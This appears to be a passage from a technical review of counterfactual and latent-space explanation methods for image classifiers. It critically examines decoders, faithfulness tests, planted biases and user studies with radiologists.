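The printed formula divides by ‖w‖ only once. At k = 0.5 the features lie on the boundary, and at k = 1 the difference between the two classes' scores has the same size as at the start but the opposite sign. The direction comes entirely from the classifier, so the scale of an external code can't distort it.

Mirror-CFE still needs a trained decoder to turn the features it moves into an image. A plain decoder worked well for small images of digits and clothes. For larger images the results were blurry or artificial, apparently because the classifier's final features don't hold fine detail. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore added skip connections, which carry detail from the classifier's earlier layers to the decoder. They also used class activation maps, which are related to Grad-CAM, to choose where changes could appear. The final image depends on these additions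 as well as on the moved features.

The decoder can also learn to change the classifier's prediction by adding invisible noise. This happened when its training rewarded images for staying close to the original pixels. Chowdhury and colleagues replaced this reward with one for keeping the distances between images in proportion to the distances between their features. Even then, they judged the first image past the boundary to be adversarial in two of the three clothing examples they show and in their blood cell example.

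Their blur test did not detect this problem. They blurred each altered image to destroy faint adversarial patterns, then checked the label again. On all three datasets, 99% of the first images past the boundary had the intended label after blurring. Either the adversarial examples they show are unusual, or blurring doesn't remove this kind of adversarial change.

### Keeping the decoder fixed, or making it invertible

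To compare classifiers, one can leave the decoder's influence in place and use the same decoder for all of them. Cohen and colleagues did this in 2023 with networks that distinguish water birds from land birds. In the training photographs, the type of bird was correlated with the background. One network was trained in the usual way and another with GroupDRO, which concentrates on the group of images with the most errors.

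For each network, the researchers altered photographs to lower the water-bird score and ran a separate classifier that recognises water in the background. They then divided the change in the background score by the change in the bird score. The ratio averaged 0.35 for the ordinary network and 0.25 for the one trained with GroupDRO, which was also much more accurate (AUC 0.92 versus 0.69).

The decoder was the same for both networks, so it can't explain this difference by itself. But it makes the remaining 0.25 hard to interpret. The GroupDRO network may still use the background, the decoder may associate water with water birds, or the background classifier may respond to the birds. Cohen and colleagues add that the decoder, trained on a broad collection of photographs, could not easily change the features of birds.

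A shared decoder may also work better for one classifier than for another. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues concluded from their maps that the JF Healthcare classifier mostly used one side of the heart and XRV-all used both. Reconstruction removed about two-thirds of the gap between JF Healthcare's outputs for enlarged and normal hearts, but only about a fifth of the gap for XRV-all. The JF Healthcare map could be one-sided because the decoder failed to reproduce evidence on the other side.

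An invertible model, such as a normalizing flow, has no reconstruction error, but it doesn't remove the effect of scale. Adding two faint patterns, (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.1, −0.1), to the four-pixel example with the pattern (3, 3, 0, 0) lets the decoder draw every possible four-pixel image, but the change along the latent gradient is still proportional to (18.06, 17.94, 2, 2). The classifier's strong response to the difference between the first two pixels has almost no effect on the map. An invertible model can also learn that certain features go together, so it may still change a pacemaker along with a heart.

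### Faithfulness scores and the quality of the generator

An experiment on time series suggests that a map's good score on a faithfulness test is weak evidence that the generative model behind it is sound. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains classifiers of signals such as heartbeats. It divides a signal into meaningful regions, then estimates each region's importance by replacing regions with plausible generated ones and measuring how the classifier's output changes.

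The faithfulness score is the correlation across regions between a region's importance and the effect of removing it. The score depends on how the test removes a region. The table compares three generators on artificial signals, first when the test replaces regions with generated ones, as GRAIL does, and then when it splices in a cruder replacement.

| Generator | Faithfulness with generated replacements | Faithfulness with crude replacements |
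|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth curves | 0.662 | −0.092 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.610 | 0.335 |
| Diffusion model | 0.430 | 0.439 |

The two columns rank the generators in opposite orders. The diffusion model had a smaller computing budget, so its 0.430 may be too low, but a user's choice of generator would still depend on which column they saw.

Menadjiev and colleagues then tested the Gaussian process directly by checking whether real signals fell within its predicted ranges as often as it predicted. On a measure where 0 means perfect agreement, it scored between 0.23 and 0.40, which is poor. Yet with generated replacements, GRAIL's explanations were more faithful than those of all 12 rival methods on every dataset. Its lead was much larger on the artificial signals than on the heartbeats, even though the generator fitted the artificial signals less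 well.

This fault may not matter for decision maps, since a latent search uses the decoded image, not the decoder's estimate of its own uncertainty. But the experiment shows that a faithfulness score can be high despite a serious fault in the generator, so one has to test the generator separately.

### Checking the decoder

The easiest test is to run the classifier on the image before and after reconstruction. Bertrand and Cardei (2026) did this in *A Diagnostic Gap Framework for Evaluating Reconstruction Fidelity in Weakly Supervised Mammography* for 520 images of breast lesions, keeping the classifiers unchanged. Two autoencoders changed the AUC for telling benign from malignant lesions by at most 0.005, but they flipped 10% to 16% of individual predictions, mostly in borderline cases. A nearly unchanged AUC is therefore not enough, and a doctor should check the score for the particular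 patient.

They also compared saliency maps of each image before and after reconstruction. With the autoencoders, the similarity was 0.87 to 0.90 for one kind of map and 0.78 to 0.84 for another, where 1 means the same pattern. So the classifier may rely on slightly different evidence in the reconstruction even when its answer stays the same. A diffusion model that added noise to the image and then removed it did far more damage, lowering the AUC by 0.253.

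The autoencoders in this test had advantages that many decoders in latent searches lack. They received the lesion's label as an extra input, which may have helped them preserve the diagnosis. They also had a skip connection, which improves the reconstruction by sending fine detail to the decoder without passing it through the code. A search that moves only the code can't change that detail. A decoder can therefore pass the before-and-after test even when the search can't alter what the classifier uses.

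GRAIL always reports the part of the classifier's output that its generated signal fails to reproduce. The equivalent for a decision map is

f(x) − f(D(E(x)))

For fluid around the lungs, this figure would average 0.22 for the JF Healthcare classifier. Printing the patient's own figure beside the map would show the doctor how much of the score the map leaves unexplained.

One can also repeat the search with a second decoder, moving each code until the score changes by the same amount. Cohen and colleagues did something similar when they mapped the same X-ray with codes of different lengths and saw the marks change. The second decoder should preferably be trained on data from different patients, because two decoders trained on the same data may link the same features. Marks that appear with both decoders are less likely to be quirks of one. If a mark appears with only one, editing the marked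 feature alone can show whether the classifier responds to it.

A stricter test is to plant a feature that the classifier is known to use. *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) measures whether counterfactual images reveal such a feature. It trains a separate detector d to recognise the feature and calculates

|d(x) − d(x′)|

where x is the original image and x′ the counterfactual. A large value means that the planted feature changed. For a latent search, however, it is safer to compare x′ with the reconstruction. If the decoder simply fails to reproduce the feature, the detector's output will change even before the search begins, and the test will appear to succeed.

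In a 2023 test with a planted feature, Cohen and colleagues used the reconstruction as the baseline for comparison. They built a biased smile classifier by adding 0.3 times the score for arched eyebrows to the score for smiling. In the example they show, lowering the original smile score barely changed the eyebrow score, and the ratio between the two changes was 0.01. Lowering the biased score visibly changed the eyebrows, and the ratio rose to 0.97. They had to test both classifiers to rule out effects of the decoder. If the eyebrows had changed for both, the decoder might have been changing them whenever it changed the smile. If they had changed for neither, the decoder might have been unable to redraw them.

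The ratio doesn't show how much weight the classifier gives to the eyebrows. If the smile score falls by s and the eyebrow score by e, the biased score falls by s + 0.3e. Setting e / (s + 0.3e) to 0.97 gives e ≈ 1.4s, so the eyebrow score fell further than the smile score despite having less than a third of the weight. The eyebrows may have been easier to change through this decoder, or the eyebrow classifier may have been more sensitive to small changes.

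## Is one map enough to describe what a classifier uses?

A search makes whatever change moves the classifier's score most easily through the decoder, as it may have done with the eyebrows, and stops when the score has moved far enough. Other changes might also have worked, but the map doesn't show them.

### A classifier that accepts either of two signs

Suppose a classifier labels a chest X-ray "ill" if it detects either an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Let u and v measure the two signs on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the score be the larger of the two:

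f = max(u, v)

The label is "ill" when the score is above 0.5. Suppose also that the decoder has one number for each sign. A patient has u = 0.40 and v = 0.35, so the score is 0.40. Raising u slightly raises the score by the same amount, but raising v slightly doesn't change the score, because u is still larger. The latent gradient is therefore (1, 0). The search enlarges the heart until u passes 0.5 and the label flips, so the map marks the borders of the heart.

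The area where fluid would collect is blank, as it would be in a saliency map, but adding fluid until v passed 0.5 would also have flipped the label. If the patient's two values had been swapped, the search on the same classifier would have produced a map of the fluid and left the heart blank. A region is blank when the search flipped the label without changing it, so a blank region isn't evidence that the classifier ignores it.

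### Sufficient, necessary or generally used

A reader could draw three claims from the map of the heart. The weakest is that enlarging the heart in this way is sufficient to change the label here. This follows because the program ran the classifier on the altered image and got the new label. Strictly, the test covers the reconstruction rather than the original X-ray, and the whole change rather than each marked part. In the brain-activity experiment by Matsui and colleagues, the top fifth of a map was almost never enough by itself to flip a correct answer.

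A stronger claim is that the heart is necessary, meaning that no change that leaves the heart alone would flip the label. The example shows that this can be false, since changing the fluid alone would also flip it. Testing necessity requires holding the heart fixed and searching again. If the label flips, the heart wasn't necessary, but a failed search is only weak evidence that it was, because the decoder may be unable to generate the alternative.

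The strongest claim is that the classifier relies on heart size in general. Take a second patient with u = 0.9 and v = 0.8. Shrinking the heart until u = 0.3 lowers the score only to 0.8, so the label is still "ill". If most ill patients at a hospital have both signs, heart size alone decides few of their labels. (Latent Shift, which calculates the gradient once, would go on shrinking this patient's heart and never get below 0.8. A search that recalculates the gradient would start to remove the fluid once the two values were level, and its map would mark both signs.)

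### Asking for several different changes

One remedy is to ask for several changes to the same image and require them to differ, as DiVE, a 2021 method, does. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, who presented it in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, were also concerned that searches tend to give trivial answers, such as adding a smile to raise a smile classifier's score. That answer is correct, but it doesn't help a developer find out why the classifier makes mistakes.

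DiVE uses a variational autoencoder whose training encourages each number in the code to control a separate attribute. For an image with code z, the program looks for n latent perturbations ε₁, …, εₙ at once by minimising

Σᵢ L_CF(εᵢ) + λ Σᵢ L_prox(εᵢ) + α L_div

The first term shrinks as the classifier's output approaches the target, although the printed formula for it lacks a minus sign. The second penalises changes to the pixels and favours perturbations that alter only a few numbers in the code. The third squares the cosine of the angle between each pair of perturbations, so it is zero when they are all perpendicular.

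Perpendicular perturbations can still all be smiles, because several numbers in the code may control different aspects of a smile. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore measure how strongly each number influences the classifier, using a quantity called Fisher information. If p is the classifier's probability for the class, their formula for the number zⱼ works out as the average of

(∂p/∂zⱼ)² / (p(1 − p))

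The numbers with the highest values probably control the smile itself. The program sorts the numbers by influence, divides them into n groups and lets each perturbation change only one group. One perturbation can still produce a smile, but the others have to change the score in some other way. A refined version, called the spectral version below, puts numbers that jointly affect the output in the same group.

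Rodríguez and colleagues counted a change as non-trivial if it flipped the classifier's prediction but left a second face-recognition network's prediction unchanged. The table shows the results for a classifier of "young" faces. Progressive Exaggeration is an earlier method that uses a GAN, and xGEM+ is the xGEMs search with DiVE's autoencoder architecture.

| Method | Non-trivial changes | Average number of attributes changed |
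|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | 5.1% | 3.74 |
| xGEM+ | 18.6% | 6.92 |
| xGEM+ with separated attributes | 34.6% | 6.70 |
| DiVE | 43.5% | 4.81 |
| DiVE, sorted by influence | 43.0% | 4.82 |
| DiVE, spectral version | 51.1% | 4.58 |

Separating the attributes in the code accounts for 16 points of the improvement over xGEM+. Grouping the numbers helped on this task, but sorting by influence didn't. The paper describes the spectral version as changing the fewest attributes, but according to the paper's own figures, Progressive Exaggeration changes the fewest.

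An image that fools the classifier while the referee sees no change of class also fits Freiesleben's definition of an adversarial example. A high percentage of such images could therefore mean either that DiVE finds hidden biases or that it finds adversarial examples. Rodríguez and colleagues report that the referee's answers correlate with people's, which is evidence that the class hasn't changed but not that the change to the image is meaningful.

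Rodríguez and colleagues also tested DiVE on a planted bias. They trained a smile classifier on photographs in which the men smiled and the women didn't, then checked how often the altered faces changed gender. When the target was "smiling", 22% changed gender, although the classifier's measured bias was 75%. When the target was "not smiling", the figures were 36% and 67%. The two rival methods also fell far short of the measured bias. Changing the smile can be enough to change the classifier's output, so a search that changes only the smile doesn't reveal the gender bias. The researchers acknowledge that DiVE could miss biases even with perfectly separated attributes, and they advise users who want more depth to ask for more explanations.

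### Ranking single controls

Heat maps that mark a mouth don't show whether its colour or its shape mattered, as Google's *Introducing StylEx* (2022) points out. Methods that morph an image smoothly from one class to another tend to change every attribute at once. StylEx, presented in *Explaining in Style* (2021), instead changes one attribute at a time. It uses StyleGAN2, a GAN with many internal settings called style coordinates, each of which often controls a single visible attribute.

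An ordinary GAN may never learn to draw the signs of a disease that a classifier detects, and then no search through it can reveal them. StylEx therefore trains the generator with the classifier. The generator receives the intended classifier output as an extra input, and the training adds a penalty

D_KL[C(x′) ‖ C(x)]

which grows as the classifier's output for the reconstruction x′ departs from its output for the original x. This should preserve more of the evidence that other decoders lose. The cost is that every new classifier needs a new generator.

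After training, a program called AttFind looks for the coordinates that matter for a class:

1. Take a set of images that the classifier assigns to other classes.
2. In every image, move each style coordinate up and then down, and record the change in the score for the chosen class.
3. Keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average rise.
4. Remove the images in which this change had a large effect, and repeat with the rest.

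Removing images lets the program find attributes that matter only for a minority of images, but it can also hide an attribute. With the classifier that accepts either sign of illness, enlarging the heart might have a large effect on every X-ray in the set. The program would then remove all the X-rays and stop before it listed the fluid.

For a single image, a researcher can test the coordinates separately or add them one by one until the label flips. Separate tests can reveal alternatives that a single map would miss. In one example, five attributes each had a considerable effect on the score for a person's age, and they weren't the five with the largest average effect across many faces. Adding coordinates one by one can reveal partial causes that would look unimportant if tested alone. In another example, it took three attributes together to flip the label of a diseased leaf.

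### One direction for a whole dataset

Sobieski and Biecek (2024) note in *Global Counterfactual Directions* that, in some cases, a set of StylEx's attributes flips the classifier's answer for a large fraction of images. They asked whether a single direction in a latent code could do this for a whole dataset, without access to the classifier's gradients.

Their decoder is a diffusion autoencoder. It stores most of an image's content in a short code, typically of 512 numbers, and the fine detail in an array of noise as large as the image. The search works as follows:

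1. Take one source image, shift its short code at random many times and decode the results.
2. Record the classifier's score for each result and its perceptual distance from the source.
3. Train a small network to predict both values from the code.
4. Use this network's gradient to find the direction that lowers the score plus λ times the distance.
5. For every other image, move the code along the same direction, try a range of step lengths and keep the best.

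A single direction flipped 96.0% of the answers about age in each of two collections of celebrity faces. For smiling, the flip rates were 97.2% and 97.5%. On chest X-rays, the flip rate was 91.4% for lung opacity, 91.1% for fluid, 89.4% for medical devices, 78.3% for airless lung tissue and 74.7% for lung lesions.

Sobieski and Biecek then repeated the search for age from five different source images. The flip rates barely varied, averaging 96.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Every direction altered the skin, but each had a different effect on the eyes and chin. Someone who saw the result of only one search could not tell from its flip rate that the others changed the face differently.

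More directions come from the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the small network's predictions. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and the program ranks them by how sharply the predicted loss curves along each one. For smiling, the best three flipped 91.4%, 78.1% and 72.7% of the answers, and each changed the cheeks and mouth differently. When the best of twelve others was chosen for each image, 94.1% of the answers flipped.

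These results show that a direction can be sufficient across a dataset, not just for one image. They also suggest that no single direction is necessary, since several work on nearly every image. One direction can also change different features in different faces. The same age direction altered a woman's skin and mouth but mainly changed the upper lip on two men. Sobieski and Biecek suggest this may be because many older men in the photographs have moustaches.

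They also propose a map that weights each pixel's change by its effect on the score. In one example, the plain difference between two images included a hair clip and the eyes, while the weighted map mostly showed the teeth and the tip of the nose. The formula adds up, over m steps, the change in score divided by the change in the pixel, then multiplies the result by the pixel's total change and divides by m. But if a pixel changes by the same amount d at every step, its total change is md, and the formula gives

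(md / m) × (total change in score / d) = total change in score

Every pixel that changes steadily therefore gets the same value, whether or not the classifier responds to it. The contrast in the example must come from pixels that changed unevenly or not at all in some steps, and these aren't necessarily the pixels relevant to the classifier.

### Putting names to the changes

With hundreds of altered images, nobody wants to describe each change by hand. Goldwasser and Hooker automate this for collections that come with labels such as "lipstick" or "glasses". For each attribute a, they train a predictor gₐ and calculate

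φₐ = (gₐ(x′) − gₐ(x)) / Rₐ

where x is the original image, x′ is the altered one and Rₐ is the range of values that the attribute can take. For a yes-or-no attribute the range is 1, so if the predicted probability of lipstick falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the score is −0.7. If the attribute is the angle of the head, with a range of 180 degrees, a turn of 45 degrees scores 0.25.

The summary over many images averages φₐ after reversing its sign for searches that lower the classifier's score. Suppose one search raises the score for "young" and adds lipstick (+0.6), while another lowers the score and removes lipstick (−0.6). Without the reversal, the average would be 0. With it, the average is 0.6, which shows that lipstick is associated with a higher score for "young".

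Goldwasser and Hooker applied this to the faces produced by their latent search, Counterfactual Attacks. They trained classifiers for "young", "attractive" and "male", which were 87%, 80% and 90% accurate, and averaged the attribute scores over 100 altered faces for each. Make-up, lipstick and arched eyebrows were associated with youth, attractiveness and femininity. Bushy eyebrows were also associated with youth, a slender nose was associated with attractiveness, and facial hair was associated with "male".

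The list can only contain labelled attributes. In one example, the search moved a face across the gender classifier's boundary partly by removing the hair below the ears. The collection has no label for hair length, so the change didn't appear in the scores. The nearest label was "wavy hair", and Goldwasser and Hooker think this is why it ranked highly for gender.

The predictors can also be wrong. To save computation, Goldwasser and Hooker fitted a logistic regression for each attribute to the latent codes of 10,000 faces. If the predictor's weights are wₐ and the search moves the code by δ, the predictor's output changes, before conversion to a probability, by

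wₐ · δ

The attribute score therefore measures how well the search aligns with the predictor's weights. In celebrity photographs, lipstick is correlated with being female, so a lipstick predictor may learn to respond to other feminine features. Its score would then fall when the search made a face more masculine, even if the lips stayed the same. Goldwasser and Hooker say that the predictors must generalise well for the scores to be reliable. But good accuracy on ordinary photographs wouldn't rule out this error, because these features occur together in those photographs. A better check is to edit only the lips and see whether the lipstick score changes, then edit everything else and see whether it stays the same.

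Even with perfect predictors, the score describes what changed in the image, and the classifier may have responded to only part of it.

### Names supplied by biologists

Microscope images of cells rarely come with lists of labelled attributes. *DiffEx* (Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues, 2025) finds separate directions first and leaves people to name them. It trains a diffusion autoencoder with the classifier's score as an extra input and a penalty for changing that score, much as StylEx does. Small networks then learn a set of directions. Training favours directions that each have a similar effect across images but differ in effect from one another. Finally, *DiffEx* ranks the directions by how far they move the classifier's score, removing images as they are explained.

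One test used images of breast cancer cells, some treated with the toxic compound latrunculin B. Three directions in the latent space each moved images of untreated cells towards the classifier's "treated" class. The first removed nearly all the cells and left one nucleus in the middle of the image. The second removed most of the cytoplasm, the material around the nucleus, but kept some of the nuclei. The third kept the number of cells, weakened the red stain and drew the nuclei together. A single map would have merged these effects or shown only one of them.

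In another test, the drug nocodazole had scattered the Golgi apparatus, a structure inside the cell. Every direction DiffEx found showed the same scattering. Bourou and colleagues suggest this may be because the images had only two colour channels. Alternatively, the classifier may have used only one feature, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Both sets of changes match known effects of the drugs, which makes the names more credible. The match is weaker evidence about the classifier. The decoder was trained on the same treated and untreated cells, so its images could show a drug's full effect even if the classifier responded to only part of it. Bourou and colleagues also tried the single-image method of Sobieski and Biecek, which found no explanation for either set of cells. They think one source image is too little when cells vary so much.

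### Changing one feature at a time

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) tests these methods more directly, using a classifier known to respond to two features. It returns to the grey squares used earlier to test SCE, with a background whose brightness predicts the correct label in 98% of the training images. Each method gets two attempts at every image, and ideally one changes the square and the other changes the background.

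Their new method, DiDAE, doesn't follow a gradient. Its encoder is a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data that others reuse for many tasks, and a diffusion model serves as the decoder. A "dictionary" lists directions in the code, each meant to stand for one concept. To change concept k, the program moves the code z along that concept's direction vₖ:

z′ = z + (c′ₖ − cₖ)vₖ

Here cₖ is the amount of the concept in the image, and c′ₖ is the highest or lowest amount found in a set of real images. A linear imitation of the classifier determines whether to use the highest or the lowest. The program then decodes the result and runs the real classifier on it.

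Bender and colleagues measure how much each attempt changed the two features, then calculate diversity as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two changes. Diversity is 100% if one attempt changes only the square and the other only the background, and 0% if both make the same change. The table also gives the share of images with a flip that carries over to a copy of the classifier, and the share of the classifier's error that retraining on the altered images removed. The second task is to recognise blond hair when the training photographs link hair colour with gender.

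| Task and method | Flips that carry over | Diversity | Error removed | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, SCE | 92.1% | 73.3% | 90.6% | 0.02 |
| Squares, DiDAE | 81.9% | 66.1% | 77.0% | 47.8 |
| Blond hair, SCE | 96.5% | 22.8% | 23.4% | 0.02 |
| Blond hair, DiDAE | 58.9% | 71.8% | 35.5% | 14.3 |

SCE, the older method, does better than DiDAE on the squares but takes about 2,400 times as much computation. It separates features by location, which works when one feature is a square and the other is the background. Hair colour and gender overlap in a face, and DiDAE's results are far more diverse there. The face comparison somewhat favours DiDAE, because the network that measured the two features was trained on the same labels as DiDAE's dictionary.

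The diversity figures for the squares are averages over four runs, with standard deviations of 42 points for SCE and 38 for DiDAE. Spreads that large would result if three runs went well and one scored zero. So neither method reliably reveals both features, even on this simple task.

DiDAE had a lower flip rate on faces because the classifier used both hair colour and gender. When an edit changed only one, the other was still evidence for the original class, and Bender and colleagues describe the outcome as close to a coin toss. With the classifier that accepts either sign, by contrast, each change was sufficient and neither was necessary. Changing one feature may not be enough to flip a decision even when the classifier uses that feature, so a failed edit doesn't show that the feature is unused.

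DiDAE can also search a large dictionary for the concepts that a classifier uses. It picks candidates with the linear imitation, edits real images along each one, and counts an edit only if it flips the real classifier's answer and moves the intended concept in the right direction. Many predicted flips fail these checks. Bender and colleagues planted a shortcut in a fireboat classifier by training it on fireboats with water jets and lifeboats without them. The imitation predicted 444 flips for the water-jet concept, of which 92 passed both checks. For a concept automatically named "hertfordshire", it predicted 309 flips, of which only 4 passed.

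Automatic names were unreliable for other concepts too. In a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars, the top concept was named "bin", but editing images along it changed the body of the car. The concept named "tracks" was actually a view straight down a receding railway line, often with no car in it. Moving images along this concept produced 40 label flips that passed the checks, so the classifier does respond to it. But on real photographs with tracks, the classifier mislabeled only 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars. A concept can therefore flip many labels in edited images without causing many errors in ordinary use.

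### Equally good models with different explanations

Explanations also differ between models. In an April 2026 study of authenticity ratings, Re Depaolini and Hasson found that saliency maps agree only weakly between different kinds of network. They also examined what the networks had learned. People's ratings of how authentic an image looked correlated strongly with their ratings of its technical quality (0.84), so a network could predict authenticity ratings by detecting technical quality.

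Two of the networks, VGG16 and EfficientNetB3, predicted authenticity about equally well, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.50. After the researchers removed the part that quality could explain, the correlations fell to 0.01 and 0.20. VGG16 had apparently learned to predict only quality, yet its maps were almost identical each time the researchers retrained it, with an average correlation of 0.99. Stable maps therefore don't show that a network has learned what its users think it has. Stability was also easy to achieve here, because the researchers retrained only a small final part of each network.

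How much different kinds of network disagreed also depended on the method. Their Grad-CAM maps agreed moderately. When the researchers instead covered patches of the image and recorded how the prediction changed, the correlations between different kinds of network were close to zero, except for 0.35 between VGG16 and the closely related VGG19. Covering patches produces more detailed maps, which may lower the agreement even between networks that use similar evidence.

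The same caution applies to a latent search, although Re Depaolini and Hasson didn't use one. A decision map for one classifier doesn't show what another, equally accurate classifier responds to, and neither classifier's map shows which features of an X-ray a doctor should look for. A hospital that replaces its classifier with an equally accurate one would need to make new maps.

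## Do these maps help people see what a classifier relies on?

Most of the tests described so far can be run without anyone looking at the maps. A map can pass them and still mislead a doctor, and a doctor can like a map without learning anything from it. Studies with people therefore have to measure how an explanation makes them feel about a classifier separately from what they can correctly say about it.

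### Two radiologists and 240 predictions

Cohen and colleagues asked two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, to judge one classifier's predictions on 240 chest X-rays, 40 for each of six findings. The classifier had predicted the finding in every X-ray, but half of these predictions were wrong according to the labels. Each radiologist saw every X-ray twice, once with three gradient maps and once with the looping animation and the Latent Shift map, which marks each pixel's largest change. Both times, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in the prediction and whether it was based on the correct feature.

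With Latent Shift, confidence in correct predictions was 0.15 points higher than with the gradient maps (p = 0.01). Confidence in false predictions was 0.04 points higher (p = 0.57). If both kinds of explanation had the same effect, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time for correct predictions and 57% of the time for false ones.

These figures don't show that the radiologists became better at detecting errors, because their confidence in false predictions didn't fall. Cohen and colleagues had expected it to fall, and they raise overconfidence as a concern, but add that some of the labels may have been wrong.

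One could still argue that confidence rose more for correct predictions than for false ones. That difference is 0.11 points, and the paper doesn't test it. The changes had standard deviations of 0.95 and 1.06, and each group contains 240 ratings (120 X-rays and two radiologists). If the ratings are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.95²/240 + 1.06²/240) ≈ 0.09

The difference is about 1.2 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The radiologists also never had to accept or reject a prediction, so the study couldn't count how many errors they caught or missed.

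*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a short report on the same study, gives results for separate findings. For masses, confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for false ones. For airless lung tissue, the changes were +0.23 and −0.03. Helpful explanations should produce this pattern, but each figure comes from about 40 ratings, and these two findings had the most favourable results of the six. The report also describes how an animation could help. The classifier sometimes mistook a port (a small device implanted under the skin for giving drugs) for a mass. In the animation the port shrank, which showed the radiologist that the classifier had not found a mass.

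Both radiologists preferred Latent Shift, but they could tell which method they were viewing, and one has the same initials as a co-author of the paper. They also always saw the map and the animation together, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

Cohen and colleagues' conclusion that the classifier generally uses the right features also calls for caution, because it rests on the radiologists' answers about the "correct feature". A radiologist can only judge whether the marks lie where she would look herself, and the ratings tended to be higher when the map overlapped more with an expert's outline.

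### Finding a planted bias

With real X-rays, nobody has a list of the features the classifier uses, so nobody can mark a reader's answers right or wrong. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by using computer-generated pictures of two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each built from eight blocks. Peeky's legs point inwards and Stretchy's point outwards. The researchers made colour a useful clue when the position of the legs was ambiguous, and linked the shape of the blocks to the type of animal. Background and posture were unrelated to the type of animal.

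They then changed one feature at a time and ran the trained classifier again. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of its predictions, compared with 7.1% for colour, 3.9% for shape and 2.6% for background. Changing the background didn't move the score in a consistent direction, so they counted the background as irrelevant.

The classifier was an invertible network φ, followed by a linear step with weights w. To make a counterfactual, the program moves the image's features z along w and runs the network backwards:

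x′ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

Here α sets how far the score moves. The classifier's own network draws the image, so no separate decoder can affect the result.

The main study recruited 240 participants online, in three groups of 80. One group saw rows of counterfactuals, another saw 50 ordinary pictures sorted into five columns by the classifier's score, and the third saw "concepts", which are highlighted regions calculated from the network's internal activity. After watching tutorial videos, participants said whether each of five features was relevant to the classifier. Sixt and colleagues registered their main hypotheses in advance and analysed 192 of the responses. The table gives the share of correct answers.

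| Feature | Correct answer | Counterfactuals | Sorted pictures | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Relevant | 100% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Relevant | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Shape | Relevant | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

Overall, counterfactuals did not significantly outperform the sorted pictures (p = 0.44), but they helped people notice the legs and the colour. The colour was the harder bias to find. In an earlier study, 50 people used sorted pictures, and only 49% of those analysed found the colour bias. The comparisons for single features were not in the registered plan, but they remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

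Counterfactuals made people worse at judging the background, because the images changed it slightly. The average change, measured with a second network, was 0.045 for the background and 0.662 for the legs. Of the 21 people who mentioned seeing a change, 12 decided the background was relevant. A decision map that showed only the largest differences might have prevented this mistake.

The figure of 84.5% may be slightly too high. Sixt and colleagues excluded people whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding, which removed 18 people from the counterfactual group but only 9 from the group with sorted pictures. If the counterfactuals caused some of those misunderstandings, the exclusions made them look more helpful than they were.

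The sorted pictures are an important comparison because they need no explanation method. Many studies compare counterfactuals only with saliency maps, which may be easy to beat. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) asked people with machine-learning experience which of two classifiers was more likely to be right about an image. Participants chose correctly 67.8% of the time with no explanation and 66.7% with Grad-CAM maps. With an artificial map designed to point to the right answer, they chose correctly 75.6% of the time, which was not a significant improvement. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

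### Predicting what the classifier will answer

In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) compared counterfactual images with two kinds of saliency map, but included no condition without an explanation. Their classifier labelled chest X-rays as pneumonia or normal. They trained one generator to redraw normal X-rays as pneumonia and another to do the reverse, with a penalty whenever the classifier did not give the redrawn image the new label. The generators redraw an image in one pass, without a latent search. They flipped 94.7% of the classifier's answers, compared with 37.8% when trained without the penalty.

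The analysis covered 118 people, only eight of whom had any experience in health care. Each person saw one kind of explanation: counterfactual images, LIME, or layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the classifier's output back through the network and divides it among the pixels. Participants viewed 12 X-rays, six of which the classifier got wrong. For each X-ray, they moved a slider from the original to the explanation, gave their own diagnosis, and then predicted the classifier's.

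Afterwards, the participants described what they thought the classifier relied on. They earned points for mentioning cloudy areas in the lungs, the sign that defined pneumonia in the training data. They also filled in questionnaires. The table shows the counterfactual group's advantage as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

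| Measure | Compared with LRP | Compared with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier's answer | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Describing what it looks for | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the system | 0.58 | not significant |
| Confidence in their predictions | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Belief that they could detect pneumonia in future | 0.78 | 0.66 |

The first two rows measure understanding, and the others measure how people felt. The counterfactual group was also less angry and more relaxed than the LRP group, but neither difference from the LIME group was significant.

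The effect on prediction is very large, but the task allowed a shortcut. A counterfactual nearly always shows the opposite of the classifier's answer, so a participant who sees the lungs become clearer as the slider moves can infer that the classifier answered "pneumonia" without knowing how it would classify another X-ray. The saliency maps made the answer less obvious, partly because Mertes and colleagues had removed the evidence against it, which had confused people in a pilot. Testing people on new X-rays with no explanation would remove the shortcut. Im and colleagues included such a test.

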